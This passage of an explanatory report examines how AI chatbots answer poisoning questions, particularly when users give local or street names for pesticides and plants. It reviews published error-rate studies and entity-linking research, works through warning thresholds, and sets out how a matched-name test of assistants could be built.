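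The friend typed the correct name herself, but that did not correct ChatGPT's mistake. ChatGPT had information about which features to look for but failed to detect them in the picture. Its second answer suggests that it could recognise the plant at least some of the time. Its earlier answer in the first conversation may have made it less likely to change its identification, but one repeat is too little to tell.

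A chatbot has also helped doctors treat a poisoning by identifying a plant correctly. Yong and colleagues cite a 2024 case from a Turkish hospital, in which a patient became restless and confused and hallucinated two hours after drinking a herbal tea. No botanist was available, so the staff showed a seed to Google's Gemini, which identified it as *Datura stramonium*, a poisonous plant. The doctors treated the patient successfully on that basis, and a botanist later confirmed the identification. They could check Gemini's answer against the patient's symptoms, while Kristi's friend had nothing to check ChatGPT's answer against until she asked someone else.

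### How often chatbots give unsafe medical answers

Individual cases cannot show how common such errors are, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and got good answers. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) report an error rate for general medical advice in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. They collected 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines about their own or their children's health, and asked four chatbots each question through the public websites. Most of the 888 answers date from late 2024.

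Doctors then rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer problematic if it was worse than what a qualified specialist would write, and unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fewest problematic answers, with 48 (21.6%), followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash with 61 (27.5%), GPT-4o with 70 (31.5%) and Llama with 96 (43.2%). Almost all of the Llama answers came from version 3.1. The share of unsafe answers was 5.0% for Claude, 13.1% for Llama and 13.5% for GPT-4o.

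Only one doctor rated each answer, so another panel might have arrived at somewhat different rates. More importantly, "unsafe" describes what could happen, not what did. Draelos and colleagues note that 43 million Americans ask a chatbot a medical question at least once a month, and calculate that a 5% rate would mean more than two million unsafe answers a month:

43,000,000 × 0.05 = 2,150,000

That figure is only a rough guide. The researchers chose questions that asked for advice because those could do the most harm, so the rate for all medical questions may be lower. On the other hand, many people ask more than once a month. Nobody knows how many users follow the advice, and all four models are now old.

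The most common problem was that the chatbot did not ask for more information. One question was about a child who had swallowed a penny. GPT-4o advised the parent to watch the child and call a paediatrician, without checking that the object was a penny. A small round battery can look like a coin and can kill a child who swallows it. The problem with "rat poison" is similar, because GPT-4o interpreted the user's word correctly but relied on it too much.

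Some of the other unsafe answers were about substances. Llama suggested putting tea tree oil on the eyelids, though it can damage the eye. It also wrongly said that most pain medicines are safe during breastfeeding. Several chatbots recommended water for babies too young to drink it safely. The chatbots identified all these substances correctly but misjudged their safety for a particular person or use.

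The study does not test whether a different name would have changed an answer. Every question was in correct English, and Draelos and colleagues leave the effects of dialect, spelling and word choice to later research. Real users often write less clearly, so the answers they get could be worse.

The chatbots tended to fail on different questions. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 of the questions, and all four gave problematic answers to only nine. Asking a second chatbot would therefore have exposed many errors, as Google Lens did with the hemlock. But a user who gets two conflicting answers still has to know which to believe. If either one warns of a poison, the safe course is to act on the warning and call a poison centre.

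### Poisoning records from a Chinese hospital

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, tested how well newer models write medical records for real poisoning cases. They used the notes of 256 patients admitted with acute poisoning to a hospital in Hubei province in 2023 and 2024. For each patient, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp read the earlier notes, in Chinese, and each drafted the record that a senior doctor writes after first seeing the patient. Three experienced emergency doctors scored these drafts and the hospital's original records from 5 to 25, without knowing who or what had written them.

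| Writer | Score, all cases (256) | Score, pesticides (48) | Score, biological toxins (31) | Errors per record | Records with serious potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.30 | 22.78 | 22.53 | 2.31 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 24.14 | 23.92 | 23.97 | 2.56 | 8 |
| Hospital doctors | 23.86 | 23.77 | 24.26 | 1.38 | 2 |

GPT-5.1 scored lowest on pesticides and on biological toxins such as wasp venom. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have been trained on more Chinese medical sources, but they did not test this. The explanation would fit the idea that models are more accurate about some countries' poisons than others'. However, the gap on pesticides is only about one point out of 25. The team also ran GPT-5.1 through its website and DeepSeek through a programming interface with chosen settings, which may have slightly affected the results.

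DeepSeek had the best overall score but also made the most errors. Most were omissions, such as leaving out an important examination finding. The scores mainly measure how complete and well reasoned a record is, so a draft can score well and still contain a dangerous mistake.

The paper's conclusions about harm do not match its numbers. Zhu and colleagues report that the models produced significantly more records with serious potential for harm. The 15 such records were split 8, 5 and 2 among the two models and the doctors, but if all three were equally likely to produce one, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six. They also report no significant difference in the average harm score, which was 0.82 for DeepSeek, 0.71 for GPT-5.1 and 0.45 for the doctors, on a scale from 0 to 7. With 256 records each and the spread they give, a difference of that size would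 almost never occur by chance. The models' drafts were probably somewhat more harmful on average, but the evidence that they produced more of the worst records is weak.

The study provides almost no evidence about local names, because it included only patients with a confirmed diagnosis of poisoning and the models worked from notes that doctors had already written. If a family had arrived with a nickname for a pesticide, someone would usually have worked out what it meant before the model saw the case. One of GPT-5.1's errors is still relevant, which is that in some records it listed the correct diagnosis as an alternative instead of the main one. A doctor reading the draft could easily correct this, but a parent at home might not know which possibility to act on.

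### Why a missed name would leave so little trace

None of these cases was discovered through poison-centre records of calls that followed a chatbot's advice, and none resulted from a misunderstood local name. This is weak evidence that errors over local names rarely hurt people. Suppose an assistant had mistaken moonsalt for a bath product, the mother had only wiped her daughter's hands, and the girl had later become seriously ill. Several people would have to notice and record different details before anyone could trace the illness to the name.

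First, somebody would have to mention the assistant. The man with bromism did so only after treatment had cleared his mind, and Nelson's mother learned what her son had been asking only after he died. Draelos and colleagues think dangerous answers may be underreported because hardly anyone will search a patient's chat history after a catastrophe. A mother who believed she had received sensible advice about a bath product would have no reason to mention it.

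To show that a name caused the error, someone would have to record the word the user typed. Hospitals seldom note the family's word for a poison. Even a doctor who identified the pesticide might write down only its active ingredient, leaving out the word that had misled the assistant.

Poison centres are especially unlikely to hear about the worst errors, because a parent who has been falsely reassured does not call. In many of the calls that do follow a chatbot's advice, the chatbot will have recognised the danger and correctly told the user to phone, so counting these calls would mix successes with failures. A centre that handles a case may also not learn that a chatbot was involved. In the bromide case, the doctors consulted the poison centre before the patient had told them about ChatGPT.

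The companies have the conversations, but those involving an unrecognised name are hard to find there too. If neither the assistant nor its filter connected moonsalt with a poison, the exchange would be stored as an ordinary chat about a bath product, and a search for conversations about poisoning would probably miss it.

Finally, someone would have to show that the name made the difference, for instance with a matched-name test, which repeats the same message with only the substance's name changed. This requires the mother's exact words and the same version of the model. OpenAI has withdrawn the version that Nelson used, so outsiders can no longer test how it would have answered if he had written "alprazolam" instead of "Xanax".

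An invented example gives a sense of how much could go unseen. Suppose that missed names contributed to 1,000 poisonings. In one case in ten somebody mentions the chatbot, in one of five of those somebody keeps the exact word, in two of five of those a laboratory confirms the poison, and in one of ten of those somebody tests the name:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8

On these figures, the 1,000 poisonings would produce less than one documented case. A lack of documented cases is equally consistent with 1,000 poisonings and with none, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

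The known cases also come from a narrow group of users. Nelson and Wan lived in the United States, where their families could find lawyers and reporters to investigate. Both used standard English names for substances. A family in a South African township that lost a child to a street pesticide would be less likely to have that help, and might not know for weeks, or ever, which chemical it contained.

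## How can a system link a local name to a substance, and what should it say when it cannot?

A family with an unlabelled bag of granules may never learn what is in it, but they need advice within minutes. If they know a local name for the product, an assistant can look it up in a database that links local names to active ingredients. If the name isn't there, the assistant should give advice that is safe whatever the bag contains. Researchers have studied such lookups mostly for medicines and medical terms, so applying their results to pesticides and household poisons is an inference.

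### From a word to a database entry

Entity linking means matching a name in a text to one entry in a reference database. A system finds the name in the message, lists the entries it might refer to, ranks them by how well they fit the rest of the message, and decides whether the best one fits well enough to accept.

Most studies skip the step of finding the name in the text. *BioELX* (Wang, Dima and colleagues, 2026) links medical terms in twelve languages but assumes that someone has already marked them. It warns that finding them automatically would add errors, especially in languages with little training data.

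The simplest way to list candidates is to compare spellings, but this can fail. Mitchell-White, Omidvar and colleagues (2026) give an example in their paper on *Lettuce*, a tool that matches medicine names to a standard medical vocabulary. Someone had reported taking "Now Foods omega-3", a fish oil supplement made by Now Foods. An ordinary word search matched the maker's name instead of the contents and suggested the company's vitamin C tablets, whereas Lettuce returned "Fish oil".

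Lettuce can also compare names by meaning. It turns each name into a list of numbers, and names with similar meanings get similar lists. Paracetamol and acetaminophen, two names for one drug, have a similarity of 0.83, where 1 means identical. But paracetamol and ibuprofen, which are different drugs, score 0.74, so a high score doesn't prove that two names refer to the same substance.

Spelling is even less reliable across languages. Wang and colleagues describe an older program that linked the French word for breathlessness, *essoufflement*, to *effleurage*, a kind of massage, probably because both words contain "ffle". About 70% of its training names were English. The team trained it further on 3.8 million names in 597 languages from Wikidata, a free public database, to teach it to group words by meaning.

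A language model then ranks the candidates, but other words in the message can lead it to choose the wrong one. For example, if the term to be looked up is "breathlessness" and the sentence says that a shortage of red blood cells causes breathlessness, the model may choose "red blood cells". Wang and colleagues reduced this error by putting markers around the term to be looked up.

### Allowing the answer "no match"

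Some systems cannot reject every candidate. The prompt in *Training-Free BioNEL-RAG* (2026) requires the model to select a fixed number of entries. *Distilling Closed-Source LLM's Knowledge for Locally Stable and Economic Biomedical Entity Linking* (2025), which works partly with patients' own wording, uses a model to rank six candidate phrases by how likely they are to mean the same thing as the original term. If a database lacked "moonsalt", the invented street pesticide, a system like these might choose bath salts as the closest match.

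Published tests often leave out names that cannot be linked to a single entry. *Bridging Lexical Divergence* (2026) excludes names with no valid entry, though it calls handling them a critical practical challenge. *BELXTR* (2026) excludes names that refer to several entries at once, as the name of a mixed pesticide would. Accuracy figures from such tests probably overstate how well a system would handle street pesticides.

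Unlisted names are common even among medicines. Mitchell-White and colleagues started with 250 drugs from hospital trials in Nottingham, but 32 had no matching entry, so they tested their tool on the other 218. Chen and colleagues had an expert code 200 real medication notes from Ontario, and 20 were too vague for even the broadest category.

*It's All About the Confidence* (Santini, van Erp and Alam, 2026) tested a remedy on the names of people and places in historical texts. The system first asks a language model whether any candidate matches, and asks it to choose one only if the answer is yes. In a collection of old newspapers where 43% of the names had no entry, this extra question raised the F1 score in all four languages, for example from 0.593 to 0.647 in French. In commentaries on Greek classics, where only 2% had no entry, it lowered the score in all three languages.

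The extra question evidently makes a system more likely to answer "no match", which helps when many names are missing from the database. Many local poison names will probably be missing for years. A wrong "no match" is also less harmful than a wrong identification, as long as the assistant responds to it cautiously.

A simple rule can also work. The best system in *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) links a name only if one candidate clearly stands out from the others, and it did better than larger language models on rare names from music history.

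Santini and colleagues also tried accepting the top candidate without further checks when its initial score was high. This reduces computation, but it would be risky for "rice tablet", the Iranian name for aluminium phosphide, because the words closely match the name of a harmless food.

### How place and date change the ranking

The same name can mean different substances in different towns and years, so a system should take both into account. It can multiply two estimates for each candidate:

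Score = (share of people in that place and year who use the name for this substance) × (chance of the message's other details if it is this substance)

Dividing each score by the total for all candidates gives a probability. In an invented example, "moonsalt" might be pesticide A, pesticide B, a bath product or something missing from the database. The mother's message says that it came from a market and has no label. The chance of seeing those details is 0.5 for each pesticide, 0.05 if it is a bath product and 0.2 if it is an unlisted product.

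| Candidate | Share using the name, her town, 2026 | Probability, her town, 2026 | Share using the name, another country, 2026 | Probability, another country, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide A | 0.10 | 13% | 0.01 | 7% |
| Pesticide B | 0.60 | 79% | 0.01 | 7% |
| Bath product | 0.20 | 3% | 0.88 | 59% |
| Not in the database | 0.10 | 5% | 0.10 | 27% |

For pesticide B in her town, the score is 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30. The four scores add up to 0.38, so B's probability is 0.30 / 0.38, or 79%. If sellers in the town had used pesticide A ten years earlier, the first two shares would be swapped for 2016, and A would be the most likely answer. A similar change happened in South Africa, where sellers replaced aldicarb with terbufos and buyers kept using the old name.

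A system should use place and date to adjust the weight it gives each candidate substance, without removing any candidates. Santini and colleagues criticise an earlier system that used dates to discard candidates before the search, because this can eliminate the right answer. Someone may still have a banned pesticide in their shed, and a family that moves abroad may take a product and its local name with them.

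The shares would be rough in practice, since hospitals seldom record the family's word for a poison. An assistant also may not know where the user is. The language of the message is only a weak clue to location, so the assistant may have to ask.

### Results for medicines and medical terms

These are some of the best published results for systems that choose or produce a standard name or code.

| Names | System | Correct |
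|---|---|---|
| Products in a Canadian government database | GPT-4o | 78.4% |
| The same Canadian products | Llama 3.1 70B | 60.3% |
| Medicines in real Ontario notes (166 clear cases) | Llama 3.1 70B | 49.4% |
| Medicines in Nottingham hospital trials | Lettuce with Gemma 3 12B | 89.9% |
| Medicines reported by people in Singapore | Lettuce with Gemma 3 12B | 45.5% |
| Medical terms in English | BioELX | 91.2% |
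| Medical terms in Thai | BioELX | 48.6% |
| Medical terms in Finnish | BioELX | 35.9% |

The two Lettuce results are the most relevant here, because the same tool and model did about half as well on names that ordinary people had reported. Nurses typed those names into a questionnaire, and the entries included brands, abbreviations and misspellings. Both scores are slightly inflated, because each is the best of 75 combinations of model and search method, chosen using the same names they were scored on.

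The results for Thai and Finnish are much better than those of earlier systems, the best of which scored 21.5% on Thai. Wang and colleagues removed every name in the test from their additional training data, so the program had to infer the meaning from related names. Of the terms it newly got right, 82% belonged to entries with names in other languages. A Zulu name for a poison might likewise be easier to link if the database also held its Xhosa and English names, provided the words are related or the program has learned what they mean.

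All the language models in these studies are small or old by the standards of December 2026. Current models would probably score higher, but the gap between formal and everyday names may remain.

### Does looking things up help?

Retrieval means looking up reference text and giving it to the model along with the question. Across all the models and both sets of medicines, Mitchell-White and colleagues found that it raised the odds of a right answer by 62%. A model that was right half the time without it would be right about 62% of the time with it:

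1.62 / (1 + 1.62) ≈ 0.62

For the names from Singapore, a plain word search put the right entry among its top ten results only 10% of the time. Yet giving those results to Gemma 3 raised its accuracy from 35.0% to 45.5%. Even when the right entry was missing, the results probably helped in some cases by showing how official names appear in the vocabulary.

The gain was larger for traditional Chinese medicines. Without help, Llama3-Chinese-8B accepted all 220 lists of ingredients it was shown, half of which were wrong. Li and colleagues then gave it the ten most relevant entries from China's official pharmacopoeia with each question. It still accepted all 110 correct lists but rejected 71 of the 110 wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 50% to 82%.

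This is close to the best case for retrieval, because every product in the test came from the same book that the system searched. The model still accepted 39 wrong lists, about a third. The prompt for the retrieval test also included warnings not to take names literally or assume that common herbs were present, which may explain some of the improvement.

Retrieval can also make a strong model worse. Combs, Saddler and colleagues (2026) used *ToxPipe*, a set of tools from the US National Institutes of Health, to give GPT-5.5 access to government toxicology reports, and measured the share of expected points its answers contained. On old toxicology exam questions, the score was 0.89 with and without retrieval. With retrieval, it fell from 0.78 to 0.71 on questions about harm to humans and from 0.56 to 0.34 on more obscure questions about rats.

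Combs and colleagues suspect that their basic set-up caused the drop. Their program filled the database with scraps of garbled text from PDF files, stored some documents several times and searched with old models. Only 57 of the human questions and 12 of the rat questions counted towards the scores, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Retrieval seems to help most when it provides a correct fact that the model lacks. For "moonsalt", a short, verified entry recording that people in one town use the word for a pesticide might be more useful than thousands of pages of toxicology, though nobody appears to have tested this.

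### What the reference data must hold

The contents of street pesticides vary, so the entry for each name should allow several active ingredients and record where and when people used the name for each one. It should also give the source of each link, because a laboratory test of a bag is much stronger evidence than a seller's word.

The entry also needs spelling variants and the name in different scripts. The lexicon that lacked these missed every Hindi statement written in Latin letters. The entry should include the name's harmless meanings too, or the system will flag ordinary mentions of rice.

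Entries for plants should include the scientific name, because "hemlock" can mean a very poisonous herb or, in North America, a conifer that people plant in hedges. An entry that reads only "hemlock: poisonous" would alarm gardeners who grow the conifer, while one that mentions only the tree could be fatal to someone who has picked the herb.

Some entries will have to be vague. Chen and colleagues had their expert mark how precisely each note could be coded, so "digestive enzyme" received a broad category instead of a guess at one substance. An entry for *halephirimi* could read "street pesticide, highly toxic, contents vary", which will still be correct when sellers change the powder.

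A description of the product's colour, form and usual container would help an assistant ask useful questions, but it may help less with the automatic ranking. Wang and colleagues found that adding descriptions did not improve their results, and in Lettuce, extra details about each entry raised the odds of a correct answer by only 9%.

Poison centres are the natural place to collect local names, since callers use them every day. Staff would need to write down the caller's own word and add the active ingredient if a label or laboratory test later identifies it. A language model could suggest further spellings and related names, but *Bridging Lexical Divergence* warns that models with weak knowledge of a subject produce less accurate ones. A person who speaks the language should check every suggestion.

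### Product registers and unlabelled goods

Many poison centres already have databases of commercial products, with ingredients reported by the manufacturers. When a caller reads out a brand name, staff can look up what the product contains.

Because brand names can be ambiguous, European Union rules on chemical labelling require a *unique formula identifier* (UFI) on most hazardous mixtures, such as many cleaning products. The company prints this 16-character code on the label or packaging and reports the mixture's composition under it to an official body, which makes the information available to poison centres. If the company changes the composition significantly, it needs a new code. A caller who reads out the UFI therefore identifies the formula in the bottle, even if the brand's formula has since changed or is different in another country.

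The code does not reveal the ingredients to the public, because companies' formulas are confidential. An assistant can't decode it but can tell the user to have it ready for the poison centre. Some products don't have to carry the code, including medicines, which have their own labelling rules.

Neither system covers street pesticides. A register needs the maker to report what a product contains, and a UFI is useful only if the label is still on the product when the accident happens. If someone pours farm terbufos into a plastic bag, nothing on the bag identifies its entry, even if the original product was correctly registered. Smuggled products may never have had an entry in the country where they are sold.

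Registers can still help if the original container is found, perhaps at the home of the relative who shared the product. An assistant can ask about the container once the child is receiving help.

### How likely must danger be to justify a warning?

An assistant will often be unsure whether a name refers to a poison. It can weigh the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that someone is in danger, H the cost of missing a poisoning and C the cost of a needless warning. On average:

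Cost of giving urgent advice = (1 − p) × C

Cost of not giving it = p × H

Urgent advice is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + H)

If missing a poisoning is 100 times as bad as giving a needless warning, the threshold for warning is 1/101, or about 1%. In the moonsalt example, the two pesticides had a combined probability of 14% even in the country where most people use the word for a bath product. If a child has got the powder in her mouth, the assistant should therefore give urgent advice, even though a bath product is the most likely meaning. A system that acts only on its top-ranked candidate would wrongly treat the powder as a bath product.

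The rule assumes that the advice prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only half, the threshold rises to about 2%.

The threshold also depends on what the assistant advises. A free phone call costs a family a few minutes, while a night journey to a distant hospital may cost a week's wages. If the journey costs ten times as much as the call, the threshold for recommending it rises from about 1% to 9%:

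10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 0.09

An assistant can therefore suggest calling the poison centre even on a slight suspicion of poisoning, and let the centre decide whether the child needs to go to hospital. But a child who is struggling to breathe, having a seizure or hard to wake needs an ambulance immediately.

The rule also treats each message separately, but people who see many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 messages about household products. In 200 of them the danger looks obvious, and half of these are real poisonings. Another 5,000 are doubtful, and 100 of these (2%) are real poisonings. The rest are harmless.

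| Policy | Real poisonings warned about | False warnings | Net benefit if 90% of users follow warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn only in obvious cases | 100 | 100 | 8,900 C |
| Warn in doubtful cases too | 200 | 5,000 | 13,000 C |

The net benefit is the harm prevented minus the cost of the false warnings, with H equal to 100 C. The wider policy is better if people continue to trust the assistant. But it gives 25 false warnings for every real one. If this makes fewer than about 70% of users follow its advice, the narrower policy is better:

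(200 × 0.695 × 100 C) − 5,000 C = 8,900 C

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly people stop trusting an assistant's warnings about poisons, so a fixed threshold of 1% may be too low for everyday use. Asking what the product is for can reduce false warnings. If the question left only 500 of the doubtful messages, including 95 of the 100 poisonings, false warnings would fall from 5,000 to 505. This works when nobody has touched or swallowed anything. After an exposure, the assistant should give safety advice first and ask its questions in the same reply.

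### What to say about an unknown product

The mother who asked about moonsalt on her daughter's hands could receive several kinds of reply.

| Reply | If it is a pesticide | If it is a bath product |
|---|---|---|
| "It's a bath product, so just wipe her hands" | She may not get help in time | Correct |
| Names one chemical and gives advice specific to it | Advice may be wrong | Needless alarm |
| "I don't know that product" | She must decide alone | Honest but not useful |
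| "What does the label say?" | Delays help, and she has said there is no label | Small delay |
| Treats it as a possible poison and refers her to a poison centre | She gets help quickly | Costs her a few minutes |

The last reply is closest to what poison-centre staff would want, because it doesn't depend on identifying the product. It might read: "I don't recognise the name moonsalt, but powders sold without a label can be strong pesticides, so treat it as poisonous for now. Take off any clothes it has touched and rinse her skin with running water. Then call the poison centre straight away, even if she seems well. Keep the bag to show them."

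The assistant can then ask whether any got in the child's mouth or eyes, what the powder looks like and what people use it for. If the child may have swallowed some, it should tell the mother not to make her vomit unless the poison centre says so. It must give the right phone number for the mother's country. Many countries have no poison centre, and there it should send her to the emergency number or the nearest clinic.

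For a product in its original packaging, asking for the active ingredient or the UFI is much more useful. A farmer in his shed who has not been exposed can easily read the label, and the answer may identify the substance. If he says he poured the liquid into that bottle himself, the label is no longer reliable.

When the assistant recognises a local name, it should still say how sure it is. It could say that people in the area usually use the name for a certain pesticide but the contents vary. The mother can repeat this to the poison centre, which can better judge which chemical fits the child's symptoms.

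### A test that changes only the name

A matched-name test can show whether local names cause worse answers. In each pair of messages, one mother asks about moonsalt and another asks about the active ingredient. Each message goes into a new conversation, so one answer cannot influence the other.

Clinicians then use criteria fixed in advance to decide whether each reply would lead to safe action. They should not know which name the user typed, so someone has to replace the name in every reply with a neutral word. A reply can pass without identifying the chemical if it treats the product as dangerous and sends the mother to the right place.

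The useful pairs are the ones where only one reply fails. Suppose that 12% of pairs fail only under the local name and 2% fail only under the chemical name. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. A standard formula for paired results gives the number of pairs:

n = [1.96 × √(0.12 + 0.02) + 0.84 × √(0.12 + 0.02 − (0.12 − 0.02)²)]² / (0.12 − 0.02)² ≈ 108

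The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With 108 pairs, about 13 would fail only under the local name and about two only under the chemical name. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more pairs. If 6% of pairs failed only under the local name and 2% only under the chemical name, the test would need about 390 pairs.

The test also needs harmless local names, to check whether the assistant treats every unfamiliar word as a poison. Some pairs might use a brand name instead of the chemical name, because an ordinary parent rarely writes "terbufos". The chemical name might lead the assistant to assume it is talking to a professional, which could change the answer for reasons unrelated to recognition.

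### Why each question needs close variants

A model can answer one version of a question well and fail on another that means the same thing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants.

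The exam does not cover poisons, and 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting pictures, so the drop may be smaller for written questions. But the models include some of the strongest of late 2026, so this is better evidence about current assistants than most of the studies of names. A parent usually asks once, in their own words, so it does not help them that another wording would have worked.

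A matched-name test could therefore include four versions of each pair of messages. The mother might say that her daughter touched moonsalt, ask whether moonsalt is safe on skin, misspell the name, or mention it at the end of a longer message. Both messages in a pair would change in the same way.

Four versions of one question are not worth four separate questions, because a model that doesn't know "moonsalt" will probably fail on several of them. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, a common adjustment for grouped data is:

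1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5

The test would then need about 270 pairs, or 68 names with four versions each, to be as informative as 108 unrelated pairs. Writing more versions about the same few names is easier than finding new names, but it adds little evidence about how the assistant handles names in general.

The choice of names also affects a test's results. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a poison test built this way would exaggerate how often names cause failures. To measure the usual failure rate, researchers should draw names at random from poison-centre calls, or from interviews in places without such records.

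### Who should write the test, and who should see it

People who use the names should write the messages. A farm worker or a grandmother knows how someone would mention the product and which harmless meaning of its name might cause confusion. Pluralis, the test of local dangers in pictures, also relied on teams from each country. Poison-centre staff can say which products cause real emergencies, and a toxicologist should check what is known about their contents. A language model is a poor choice for writing the messages because it would leave out names it hasn't learned.

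The names in the test should stay private. A published list of poisons that safety systems miss could help someone evade those systems and could endanger a person in a suicidal crisis. Developers might also train their models on the published names, deliberately or by accident, and the models would then pass the test without getting better at other names. Combs and colleagues suspect that this kind of training may have inflated GPT-5.5's score on toxicology exams from 2000 to 2007.

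Keeping the test questions private makes the results harder to check. Kelly and colleagues compromised by releasing about 20% of their questions. For poisons, even a small sample of real names would carry some risk. Researchers could instead publish their method, the overall results for each language and a few messages with invented names. A health ministry or poison centre could hold the full set and let independent researchers inspect it.

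The organisation holding the test could tell developers privately which names their assistant missed, so that they can fix the failures. Those names would then be useless for measuring progress, because a developer could add them one by one. The next round would need new names from the same communities.
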